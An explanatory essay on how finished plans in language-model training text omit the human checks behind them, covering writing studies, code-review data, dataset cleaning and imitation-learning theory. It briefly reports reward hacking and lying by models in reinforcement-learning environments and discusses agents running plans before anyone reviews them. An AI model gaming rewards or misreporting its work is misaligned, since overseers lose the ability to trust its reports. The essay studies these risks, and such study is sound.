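# Finished Plans in Training Text and the Human Checks They Leave Out

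## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large collection of human writing and then produce text. The collection contains many plans, from software migration guides to treatment protocols. Most are finished plans, meaning final versions that leave out the work that led to them. The people who wrote them often threw away a draft, tried the plan out, asked somebody, or decided that part of it was wrong to do. Their documents seldom record these four kinds of step, which are called the unrecorded checks. The worry is that a model that learns from these documents will produce plans in the same confident form without doing the checks.

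### How developers build a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole collection. The penalty for a token is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if the model gave it 0.2. Only tokens in the text enter this sum, so a draft that the writer deleted affects it only through whatever traces the draft left in the final text.

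Everything after that is post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods of post-training, which include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a high score. The score can come from people who judge the answers, or from an automatic test of whether code runs or a sum is right.

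Reinforcement learning also helps produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and fitted every line of the riddle to that answer, explaining that a sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean. Its chain of thought includes the candidates it rejected, which human documents rarely do.

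An agent carries out steps itself, by running code or using websites and other tools, so a flaw in its plan can do damage before anyone has read the plan.

### A plan for moving a database

Suppose an engineer has to move a company's customer records to a new database. The first draft of the plan copies everything in one night and then wipes the old machine. Rereading it, the engineer sees no way to recover the data if the copy fails, and abandons that plan. The engineer is also unsure about the nightly backup, so he or she phones a colleague, who admits that nobody has tried to restore it since the spring. A dry run on a copy of the data then stops halfway because several thousand old records hold dates in a format that the new database rejects. The second draft also deletes accounts that have been idle for five years. This would save money, but some of those customers may still need their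 old invoices, and the engineer decides that destroying them without asking would be wrong.

The document filed by the company has ten numbered steps. It mentions no abandoned draft, phone call, dry run or moral concern. Some of their results remain in the steps: step two is to restore the backup on a spare machine, step four is to convert the old dates, and step nine is to move the idle accounts to an archive. Someone who had not been there would take these for ordinary good practice. Training on the document exposes a model to the ten steps but not to how the engineer arrived at them.

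### Four claims

The argument that such training is dangerous consists of four claims:

1. Finished plans omit the unrecorded checks.
2. Those checks supply much of the safety of human planning.
3. A model that trains on the documents does not acquire the checks.
4. The model's plans are therefore more dangerous than the human plans they resemble.

The evidence for one of these can be strong while another fails, and a claim may be true of dry runs but not of moral second thoughts.

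The claim that training text leaves out human checks would be false if ordinary text contained plenty of them. People do record some of their checking in version histories, accident investigations and forum threads where somebody asks why a restore failed. A model needs enough examples to learn the pattern, not a full history for every plan, and nobody can say in advance how many examples that takes.

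Experiments on models cannot show whether the checks supply much of the safety, because that is a question about people. The claim that they do would be false if engineers who skipped the phone call and the dry run lost data no more often than engineers who did both. That might happen because the engineers who skipped the checks already knew from experience what they would show, or because something else protected the data, such as a manager who has to approve the plan or a system that keeps deleted records for thirty days.

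If a model checked and repaired its own plans after pretraining alone, that would refute the claim that training on documents does not pass the checks on. There is some evidence in that direction. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and tested whether copies of models saved at different stages of pretraining could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early and improved steadily, and a fairly small model, OLMo-2-7B, showed it on the six test tasks after 4 trillion tokens of text. But these errors were planted, and full self-correction requires a model to notice and repair an error in its own output without anyone pointing it out. The experiments in *From Emergence to Control* (2025) came closer to testing that. On a set of mathematics problems, a purely pretrained model reflected on its own work unprompted in about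 0.6% of cases, far less often than models whose further training drew on reinforcement learning.

So the unqualified claim looks wrong, at least for mathematics. Predicting text seems to give a model some ability to repair errors, but the model seldom uses it. Neither experiment shows whether a model would stop to ask if idle customers need their invoices.

The conclusion that the model's plans are more dangerous depends on the other three claims and on the assumption that nothing else makes up for the missing checks. It would be false if the person who received the plan did a dry run anyway, if the model made so few mistakes that it needed less checking than an engineer does, or if the results of other people's checks gave enough protection. The last is a serious possibility. A model that has processed thousands of migration plans will probably include a step for restoring the backup, because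 so many engineers learned to include one. But it cannot copy from those plans the fault in this particular company's dates. Two plans can match word for word and still differ in risk, because the engineer's steps have worked on a copy of these records and nobody has tried the model's.

### Where the claims come from

No single paper makes this whole argument, which draws on studies of writing, self-correction, and imitation. Researchers who work on imitation dispute whether copying people is a safe way to build an AI at all. The most familiar part of the argument is probably the idea that text omits the thinking behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, "Words only trace our real thoughts." He argued that nobody can put the underparts of thought into a dataset, so a developer who has only people's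 words to imitate will struggle, and probably fail, to build a powerful system from them. His conclusion is about ability and leaves open how safe the resulting plans would be.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the omission claim its most exact form, for mathematics. They write the true origin of a solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

Here q is the question, the s terms are the written steps, a is the answer, and the z terms are latent thoughts, the unwritten thinking behind the text. Published solutions leave out the z terms. This hardly matters for school algebra, where the textbook steps are more or less the ones anyone would take, but it matters a great deal for hard problems. The paper's example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points. The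 solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that led nowhere, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry first. The solution is easy to find online, but the failed attempts are almost absent.

Xiang and colleagues also cite data on solution length. On a set of competition problems, models other than OpenAI's o1 series, an early family of reasoning models, wrote solutions about as long as the published human ones. This is indirect evidence that those models had learned the form of the finished solution and not the search for it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) likewise treat web text as the compressed outcome of a longer process, and they have models reconstruct the missing thoughts.

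These researchers wanted models that solve more problems or learn from less data. Applying their point to safety takes a further step, and mathematics may be a poor guide to it. A reader can check a proof by reading it, but a migration plan that looks flawless in writing can still fail when someone runs it.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that writing the plan an engineer would have written is a different task from planning as an engineer does. GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.

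Suppose a web page lists triples of numbers: the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the page only had to choose two primes and multiply them. The product comes first in the text, so a predictor would have to factor it, which is much harder. People may also spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in a fixed number of internal steps, which Yudkowsky loosely put at 200. When a writer makes mistakes, the predictor has to work out which ones are coming, and it need not be error-prone to do so, just as an actress can play a careless person without being careless herself. Yudkowsky concluded that the prediction task is different from being a human and harder, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do.

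The engineer added the date conversion after a dry run failed. A model can write the same step because similar documents often contain one, so the step in a model's plan isn't evidence that anyone tested anything. But a good enough model would predict the engineer's text better if it represented the worries and discarded drafts that shaped it. Yudkowsky describes the model's task as capturing "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". This doesn't show whether the model would use those thoughts to correct a plan of its own.

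Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied the same day. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether it does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting the human's own reasoning. One could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict a person reasoning step by step about how it will turn out. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, the model has copied useful steps of human thought, and the steps work for it for the same reason that they work for people. Christiano called this an empirical question. If the second method does give better answers, models can copy human checks too, to the extent that people wrote them out in the training text.

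Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, objected to the contrast itself. He argued that human brains also learn by prediction, partly by minimising errors in their predictions of sensory input. In his view, the systems differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits. A system with limited resources may predict somebody's systematic mistakes most efficiently by emulating the process behind them. It could therefore end up thinking much as that person does, though it could also think in some quite alien way. Scott Alexander makes a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet an adult doing sums is not aware of predicting anything. On this view, the training task shapes a system but does not determine how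 it works inside.

This reply refutes the view that no predictor can check its work. But the brain and the model still learned from different data, and the argument about finished plans depends on that difference. The engineer's brain predicted what the colleague would say about the backup and how the dry run would go, was wrong about both, and learned from the errors. During pretraining, the model had only the ten steps of the finished plan to predict.

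### What post-training complicates

The model discussed so far only predicts human text, and few people now use a model like that. One LessWrong reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what such a system could do "academic in 2024". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Even the pretraining text is no longer purely human. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, then describes "rigorous post-training" to turn the result into an assistant with particular values.

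When a model of this kind produces a confident migration plan with no dry run, the finished plans in its pretraining text are only one possible cause. Human judges may have preferred short, assured answers. A scoring rule may have rewarded finishing the task but not testing first, or another model may have written synthetic plans with the same gap. Anthropic's system card has a section on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and lying in reinforcement learning environments.

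Good behaviour is just as hard to trace. A model that proposes a dry run may have picked up the habit in post-training, in which case the proposal isn't evidence of what the documents contained. To separate the effects of post-training from those of the documents, researchers need to compare either the same model before and after post-training, or two models trained on text that differs only in whether it includes the checks.

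## How the checks drop out of the written record

A plan goes through many steps before it reaches a training collection. Somebody thinks of it, writes it down, rewrites it and perhaps publishes it, and years later a developer's software downloads the page and cleans it. The engineer's phone call, abandoned draft and dry run could each disappear at a different step.

### What people never write down

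The phone call probably left no text. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought such gaps between a plan and the work it refers to were normal. Her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) argued against the view, then common in AI research, that a plan is a program in somebody's head and acting means running it.

The report, which became a book in 1987, opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only an island to reach, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the boat. This navigator can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argues that the European does much the same thing. The chart supplies a ready account of the voyage, but at sea the European, too, has to deal with whatever comes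 up.

On this view, a plan has to be vague because nobody can foresee the exact circumstances in which they will carry it out. During the work, people use the plan as a resource, the way a walker uses a map. The map can omit most of the terrain because the walker will be standing in it, but nobody can work out from the map alone how it corresponds to the ground. Afterwards, people describe what they did as though it had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising.

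"Convert the old dates" is a usable instruction for a colleague who can open the database and look at the dates, but a model in pretraining has only the written plan.

Writing more down would not close the gap completely. Suchman recounts an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told students to write out a short conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. The task grew as Garfinkel demanded more precision, because each explanation brought in more things to explain, and the students eventually gave up and called it impossible. If Suchman is right, some of the missing material never existed as text or even as a definite thought. A perfect recording of the engineer's screen would recover the first draft of the plan, but it might not show any of the unease that led to the phone call.

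In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon replied to the school of thought that grew up around such ideas, which they described as denying that symbolic processing lies at the heart of intelligence. That dispute is about what goes on in people's heads. Even if the engineer was carrying out an internal plan, the company's document is separate from that plan and was written for readers who had the database in front of them. The more serious limit here is that Suchman offers an argument and a case study of people using a photocopier, but does not measure how much checking goes unwritten.

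### Text typed and then deleted

Deleted text is easier to measure, because software can log the keystrokes. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten computer science graduate students for four months as they wrote research papers in Overleaf, an online editor. The dataset covers five papers and 61,504 writing actions. The counts for the five papers total 118,960 words added and 62,679 deleted, or about 53 deleted for every 100 added. The ratio ranged from 30 to 68 per 100 across the papers.

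Most of the deleted text was probably just wording, so the deletions don't show that half of what the students first thought was wrong. Annotators labelled each action with its purpose. Producing new text made up 57.4% of actions and rewording for clarity 11.5%, while corrections to numbers, equations and other evidence made up only 0.7%. That is about 430 actions across all five papers, and a single correction may take several. But these few corrections are what matter for safety, and a reader of the finished paper can't tell that a reported correlation had a different value a month earlier.

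The students also left notes to themselves in comments, which the typesetting software skips. One example in the paper reads "need diff. stress testing" and then "exp. setup?" These doubts about testing would not appear in the printed version.

Large revisions are much rarer than small ones. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) reports 5,352 revisions of at least 100 characters in the keystroke logs of 2,526 essays. Their sizes roughly followed a power law,

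p(V) ∝ V^−α, with α ≈ 3

where V is the number of characters inserted plus the number deleted in one revision. With α = 3, the share of revisions above a given size falls to a quarter each time the size doubles. So about one in four of these revisions would exceed 200 characters, and about one in a hundred would exceed 1,000, which is enough to replace a short paragraph with another of the same length. The researchers relied on software to decide where each revision ended, and had not validated it against human judgements on these essays.

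So essay writers mostly make small corrections. An engineer who rereads a whole plan and abandons it would be very unusual by the standard of these data, though that one decision may prevent more damage than all the small corrections together. Keystroke logs also don't record anything a writer rejects before typing it.

People make further changes even to a finished text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed 869 logs of researchers editing finished abstracts, some of them written by AI, and counted 236,033 edits, or about 272 per log. These are keystroke-level edits, so 272 of them may amount to only a few rewritten phrases.

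### Proposals that go nowhere

Some plans fail entirely and may leave no finished document to collect. Software is the best place to count these failures because code review tools record both merged and abandoned changes. In many projects, a contributor submits a change, other developers review it, and the contributor revises it until someone merges it or everyone gives up.

*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) drew on 146,612 open-source code changes from Eclipse, LibreOffice and GerritHub. Contributors or reviewers had abandoned around 12% of them. The share of all work that is discarded is higher, since developers throw away many attempts without submitting them.

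The 12% are not necessarily all mistakes that review caught, though. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) examined changes that contributors had abandoned in ten popular GitHub projects. These changes tended to be more complex, to come from less experienced people and to have longer reviews. Features of the contributor, the project and the review process predicted abandonment better than features of the change itself. Some of these changes may have been good work by newcomers who lost patience after repeated rounds of comments.

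Disagreement between reviewers is a better sign that somebody saw a problem. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) looked at changes in the OpenStack and Qt communities that had received conflicting scores from reviewers. Developers eventually integrated 71% of them and abandoned the other 29%. Here too, the reasons for abandoning a change were often not about the code. Abandoned changes that had split reviewers most sharply suffered from external issues more often than other abandoned changes did. The integrated changes matter more to the argument about finished plans, because reviewers raised concerns and developers dealt with them by revising the change, discussing it or waiting for a better time to integrate it. The code that users download contains the outcome but usually no sign that anyone had objected.

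### Records that have to look orderly

A document can look more settled than the work was, even if nobody deleted anything. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, followed one overdue bill through a company's accounting office. In the official seven-step procedure, the order, the delivery record and the invoice arrived, a clerk matched and audited them, and the office paid the bill and filed the papers.

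In this case the bill was for two items from an eight-item order. The original order was missing, the delivery record showed that everything had arrived, and the office could find invoices for only two of the other six items. The clerk and a supervisor searched through past payments. The clerk then noticed that one invoice was the second page of two, and that its tax was wrong for the single item it listed. The four remaining items had to be on the lost first page, so the office had evidently paid for them already. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier for a copy. The office then paid the bill, in Suchman's words, "by acting as though the record were complete", and filled in the papers afterwards.

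Someone who opened the file a year later would find the order, delivery record, invoice and payment in sequence. Suchman denies that the staff were faking anything. Outside auditors might open the files at any time, so putting them in order was part of the job, and the staff used the ordered files to show that they had followed the procedure. This example covers one bill in one office, and accountants have unusually strong reasons to keep tidy records. But a migration plan also has readers who want instructions and have little need to know how the author arrived at them.

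The accounting office also shows what happens to checks made after a document is written. The purchase order, itself a small plan, went out in three copies. The receiving department ticked off deliveries on its own copy, and the clerk noted part-payments in the margin of another. Only someone who put the papers together could tell whether the purchase had gone as intended.

The same is true of larger plans. Suppose the company in the migration example runs a pilot with one branch, loses a day of orders, and cancels the project. The ten-step document stays the same, and the cancellation is in an email, a budget or the memory of the people at the meeting. If the plan is on a public website, it can end up in a training collection alongside plans that worked, with nothing to tell them apart. Outside software, it is hard to estimate how often this happens, because offices rarely have a tool that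 counts the plans they shelve.

### What cleaning removes

Before training on web pages, developers extract the main text, filter out what looks like poor quality, and remove duplicates. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces how several well-known collections did this. C4, an early and widely used one, kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark. That rule deletes headings, and it would also delete a step such as "Restore the backup on a spare machine" if the writer had left off the full stop. It could also delete a hurried comment underneath warning that the restore had failed.

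Later collections used gentler methods, but their developers often chose them for speed or yield. DCLM's developers, who built another web collection, chose an extraction program that was eight times faster than the alternative at the same benchmark quality, and noted that it kept about 10% more text. Freeburg focuses on headings and markup and doesn't measure what happens to discussions, so it is unclear whether extraction removes more of the doubts than of the plans. The article does show that such decisions change the training text and that dataset descriptions omit many of their effects.

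More detail is available for one collection. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, published their cleaning rules, and trained two models on the result. Several of the rules bear on the unrecorded checks:

- Research papers from arXiv pass from their LaTeX source to HTML and then to plain text, which should drop hidden comments like the student's note about stress testing.
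- For wikis, the collection keeps only the latest version of each page, so the whole edit history goes.
- In threads from GitHub, the researchers removed comments by bots. Many software projects use bots to post test results, so this may delete the record that a change failed its tests.
- Two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

The last rule can erase a revision completely. A plan of 1,000 words contains 981 overlapping sequences of 20 words. If the author replaces one 15-word step with another of the same length, 34 of those sequences change, or about 3.5%. The rule treats the old and new versions as duplicates and keeps only one, even though the changed step might be the one that stops the engineer from wiping the old machine.

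Cleaning also removed a larger share of informal text than of polished papers. Kandpal and colleagues lost about 3% of the documents in their largest set of research papers, 23% of the GitHub threads and 29% of the chat logs. They filtered the threads and logs for length and toxicity, but did not apply those filters to those papers. They also discarded 87% of the openly licensed web pages and only 7% of the documents from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, so the cleaning did not single out discussion.

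### Where doubt survives

Training text still contains a fair amount of checking, because people tend to write about what they are doing when it stops working. Suchman made the related point that skilled action needs no explicit rules while it goes smoothly, and that people spell out procedures when equipment breaks or puzzles them. Text about problems should therefore include many of the steps that plans leave out, and the Common Pile has plenty of such text.

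| Source | Share of main training | Share of final phase | What one document contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 13.5% | 15.0% | A question, its answers, and the comments on each |
| Wikipedia and related sites | 8.6% | 15.3% | The latest version of an article or a discussion page |
| GitHub threads | 6.1% | None | A reported problem or proposed change, with comments |
| UK parliamentary debates | 1.4% | None | A complete session |
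| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.8% | None | One channel's messages for one day |
| US government publications | 0.2% | None | For example, a transcript of a congressional hearing |

Finished plans leave out the checks that went into them, but other text in the training data does show people checking. Stack Exchange, GitHub threads, parliamentary debates and chat logs together supplied about 22% of the roughly one trillion tokens in the main phase of training, or more than 200 billion. Much of this text must be routine questions and small talk, but even a small fraction of it would give a model a very large number of examples of people doubting, testing and changing their minds.

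The written record often lacks the link between a proposal and the objection to it. Stack Exchange preserves this link best. If someone proposes a way to move a database and a commenter objects that it will corrupt the dates, the proposal and the objection are in the same document, usually a few lines apart. Even there the order of events is lost, because the accepted answer comes first and the rest are sorted by votes. A method that three people tried and rejected may come last or not appear at all.

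GitHub threads keep the comments with the description of a proposed change. They preserve each comment as first posted, so a hasty opinion survives even if its author later edited it. The finished code comes from a different source and forms separate documents. Wikipedia similarly separates an article from its "talk" page, where editors argue about it. A chat log can break off at midnight in the middle of a problem, and it can mix several conversations. Regulations.gov, a US government site, publishes proposed rules with comments from the public, but Kandpal and colleagues describe taking only the documents that federal agencies published there, so a proposed rule can enter the collection without the comments that objected to it.

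The separation matters because a model predicts each token only from earlier text in the same sequence. Kandpal and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English. If the argument that led to step nine of a plan is in another document, the model may well learn from both, but nothing in the training task requires it to connect them. Longer sequences would help with long threads but do little for discussions the developer stored elsewhere.

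Other collections contain similar material, mostly for reasons unrelated to checking. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), its contributors included Ubuntu chat logs because they expected human dialogue to be useful for chatbots. The Pile, an influential open collection from 2020, also included those logs, along with emails from the energy company Enron. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) explains that the emails surfaced during the investigation into Enron's accounting, and that the collection's other sources typically lacked email. Internal email is a likely place for an engineer to ask whether a backup works, but Enron's became public only because of a fraud investigation.

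The Common Pile has no dedicated source for mailing lists or accident reports, although its web pages and government publications may include some. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish breakdowns this detailed, so outsiders can't tell how much discussion those models train on. The Common Pile's proportions may also be atypical, because it is restricted to openly licensed text and so contains few personal blogs, tutorials and hobby sites.

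Kandpal and colleagues also dropped the GitHub threads, parliamentary debates and chat logs from the final phase of training, which used sources they considered high quality. They estimated quality largely by training a small model on each source and testing it on common sense and general knowledge. A source would get no particular credit on such a test for showing people catching each other's mistakes. The final phase used under 4% of the tokens, and Stack Exchange remained in it.

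The surviving discussion covers some checks much better than others. GitHub and Stack Exchange are full of failed tests, second attempts and requests for help, nearly all public and many about software. Moral objections appear in parliamentary debates and hearings, but they are usually about laws and seldom about a particular company's plan. The engineer who decided not to delete the old customer accounts had no public tracker where they could report the problem.

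## What a perfect or imperfect imitator of finished plans inherits

Many drafts are missing from the record because somebody noticed they were bad. A model that learns from the surviving plans therefore learns from better-than-average examples, and it may benefit from people's checks without doing any itself. This is probably the best objection to the argument about finished plans, and a short formula makes it precise.

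Let q(d) be the chance that people draft plan d, and s(d) the chance that d passes their checks. The share of d among published plans is then

p(d) = q(d)s(d) / Σ q(d′)s(d′)

where the sum runs over every plan that people might draft. Take some invented numbers. Engineers draft 1,000 migration plans, of which 200 are dangerous. Their checks catch 90% of the dangerous plans and reject none of the safe ones. That leaves 800 safe plans and 20 dangerous ones, so only 20 of the 820 published plans are dangerous, or 2.4%, compared with 20% of the drafts.

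An imitator is a system trained to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. A perfect one would write each plan d with probability p(d), so 2.4% of its plans would be dangerous too, even though it checked none of them. If the engineers had repaired the 180 bad drafts they caught instead of discarding them, the figure would be 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

The size of this benefit depends on how well the checks separate safe plans from dangerous ones. If both pass at the same rate, s(d) cancels out of the formula and the published plans are as dangerous as the drafts. The abandoned code changes suggest that real checking falls between perfect separation and none.

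Still, the objection holds for a perfect imitator that writes familiar kinds of plans, if the same people handle those plans in the same way and the documents contain everything the writers relied on. Any of these conditions can fail.

### Unfamiliar cases

The imitator inherits the results of past checks but not a procedure for checking a new plan. This makes little difference when the plan involves a common database that appears in thousands of documents. An engineer working with an unusual system will draft worse plans than normal, but can still test them with a dry run.

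Suppose 10% of the model's plans for such systems are dangerous. Without a check, that share stays at 10%. The engineers' check would remove nine of the ten dangerous plans in every 100 and leave the 90 safe ones, reducing the dangerous share to 1 in 91, or 1.1%.

The same check might achieve very little on familiar plans. The engineers' checks already missed the 20 dangerous plans among the 820, so if the model reproduces those plans, the same checks may miss them again. The 90% catch rate may not carry over perfectly to unfamiliar systems either, because people design tests around faults they have met before.

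*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains more formally what goes wrong in unfamiliar cases. Developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from an imitator's behaviour, hoping that the imitator rules out anything a person would never do. The paper considers an imitator that weighs many hypotheses about how the person behaves. When the imitator has little evidence, some hypotheses that permit strange actions still fit, so it cannot rule those actions out. The resulting rule is roughly "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and its weakness is the condition in brackets. The paper argues for an imitator that instead follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

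Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a cautious imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human. If it gives 60% to deleting some accounts and 10% to archiving them, it asks the human the other 30% of the time. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting also has an upper limit. This is a safety guarantee of a sort when the event is a disaster.

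This imitator performs one of the unrecorded checks, but only because its designers built in a rule that makes it ask. Learning to predict documents would not give it that rule. A sufficiently pessimistic imitator can also rule out every available action.

### Checks that come after the document

A manager's refusal or a failed pilot can still stop a plan after publication. Suppose these checks catch 80% of the 20 dangerous plans. Then four of the 804 plans that are carried out are dangerous, or 0.5%. If an agent runs its plans as soon as it writes them, 2.4% of the executed plans are dangerous, nearly five times the share.

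This can happen even if the agent's plans are identical to the engineers' plans. The extra danger comes from how the company uses the agent, so the company could remove it by sending the agent's plans to the same manager and running the same pilots. That makes this problem easier to fix than the others in this section, at least until the agent writes more plans than the manager has time to read.

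### Facts that the document leaves out

An imitator can also go wrong on a familiar task, even with unlimited examples, if the human knew something the document omits.

Suppose that 5% of a company's backups are broken and that only a phone call reveals which ones. An engineer calls before writing each plan, then writes "delete the old copy" if the backup works and "keep the old copy" if it doesn't, so the engineer never loses data. None of the plans mention the call, and 95% of them contain the instruction to delete. A perfect imitator therefore writes that instruction 95% of the time, whether or not the backup works.

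| | Backup works (95% of cases) | Backup is broken (5% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator writes "delete the old copy" | 90.25%: no harm | 4.75%: the company loses its data |
| Imitator writes "keep the old copy" | 4.75%: some wasted storage | 0.25%: no harm, by luck |

The imitator loses data in 4.75% of cases. More training examples would not help, because it already produces the two instructions at exactly the right rates. Nobody could tell its plans from the engineers' plans by reading them. It sometimes writes the cautious instruction, but at random, so the instruction rarely appears when the backup is broken.

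Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out the general form of this problem at DeepMind. If θ is the hidden fact and a is an action, a model that cannot observe θ learns to act with the average frequency

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ)P(θ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices without that knowledge opens each box half the time, which is a sensible response to not knowing.

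In the expert's records, the box the expert opened always contained the prize. So a model that has just picked box 1 at random predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, even though the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The same thing happens in the migration plan. The engineers wrote "delete the old copy" only after confirming that the backup worked, so in their documents that instruction is proof of a good backup. Once the imitator has written it, the most likely continuation is the rest of a plan for a company whose backup works, and a later step may depend on restoring from that backup. But writing the instruction doesn't change the backup, which still has a 5% chance of being broken.

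Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the study of causes. An intervention sets the action from outside, so the action carries no information about the facts that would normally have led to it. In symbols, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). An ordinary text predictor does not distinguish its own words from other people's, because both are tokens in the sequence.

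Later evidence can fail to correct the mistake, as another of their examples shows. A player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert in the records knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The expert would have been six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best one, and a loss is only a third as likely on the best machine as on another. A model that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies 6 × 1/3 = 2, so losing on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it leaves out the factor of six, and the odds correctly fall to a third of their previous value.

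In one sample run of 20 rounds, the deluded model chose machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times, though machine 1 was best. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it had almost completely settled on machine 1 by the last five rounds.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar game over 2,000 rounds. In the unfavourable settings, an imitator that had learned only from recorded demonstrations picked a machine at random and stayed with it, so it was right about a fifth of the time. An imitator that had trained by acting for itself matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Small changes in the settings could make the demonstration-only imitator fail where it had succeeded before. Swamy and colleagues call this habit of repeating the previous action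 latching, and engineers working on self-driving cars had already noticed it.

The imitator that learned from recordings also coped with a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the expert chose the best machine 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, a loss on machine 3 would multiply machine 3's odds by 96 × 1/3 = 32 instead of 2. So the cleaner the demonstrations are, the harder it is for the imitator to detect its own mistakes. Finished plans are very clean demonstrations, but this is an inference from toy games, and nobody has measured the effect on plans.

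The problem is probably smaller for language models than these games suggest. Ortega and colleagues point out that it nearly vanishes when the model can observe enough to infer the hidden fact. An agent with access to the backup system can check the backup itself, though it may not think to. Some training text also comes from people who knew as little as the model does. Someone who answers a stranger's question on Stack Exchange cannot phone the stranger's colleague, so a careful answer will suggest testing the backup first, and a model that copies it gives good advice. The danger is greatest when a model imitates an insider who had already phoned the colleague.

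#### When an imitator asks

The Alignment Forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* applies the same reasoning to questions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a model to give the recorded human action the highest possible probability. According to the post, prompting a language model to act as an agent is essentially a scaled-up version of this.

People ask about what they don't know. Suppose the engineers remember the last restore in four cases out of five, so they need to ask about the backup in only one. The imitator will also ask in one case out of five, although it never has the answer. In the other four it in effect guesses, and writes as confidently as an engineer who remembered, so readers can't tell that it guessed. Conversely, a model that has more information than the human will ask some unnecessary questions.

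The post attributes the invented facts in GPT-2 and GPT-3 output to this mechanism, but reports no experiment that separates it from other causes. It also argues that reinforcement learning should help, because an overconfident agent gets less reward, though a badly designed reward creates its own problems.

Even Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator, which asks when it is unsure what the human would do, might not help with the backup. After enough examples, it would be quite sure that engineers delete the old copy in 95% of cases, and it would stop asking. It should still be unsure about the backup, because it would have learned only how engineers behave.

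### Mistakes that build up over a long task

A plan may have ten steps, but an agent that carries it out may take hundreds, each starting from the situation the earlier steps created. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's mistakes can then multiply.

Suppose a task has T steps, and an imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step in the situations the expert gets into. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never entered, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case, it then makes a mistake at every later step. A mistake at the start can spoil all T steps, and one halfway through can spoil T/2. Averaging over when the first mistake happens gives about εT²/2 mistakes when ε is small, though the result is usually stated as an upper limit of T²ε. With 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate, that limit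 is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if no mistake led to others.

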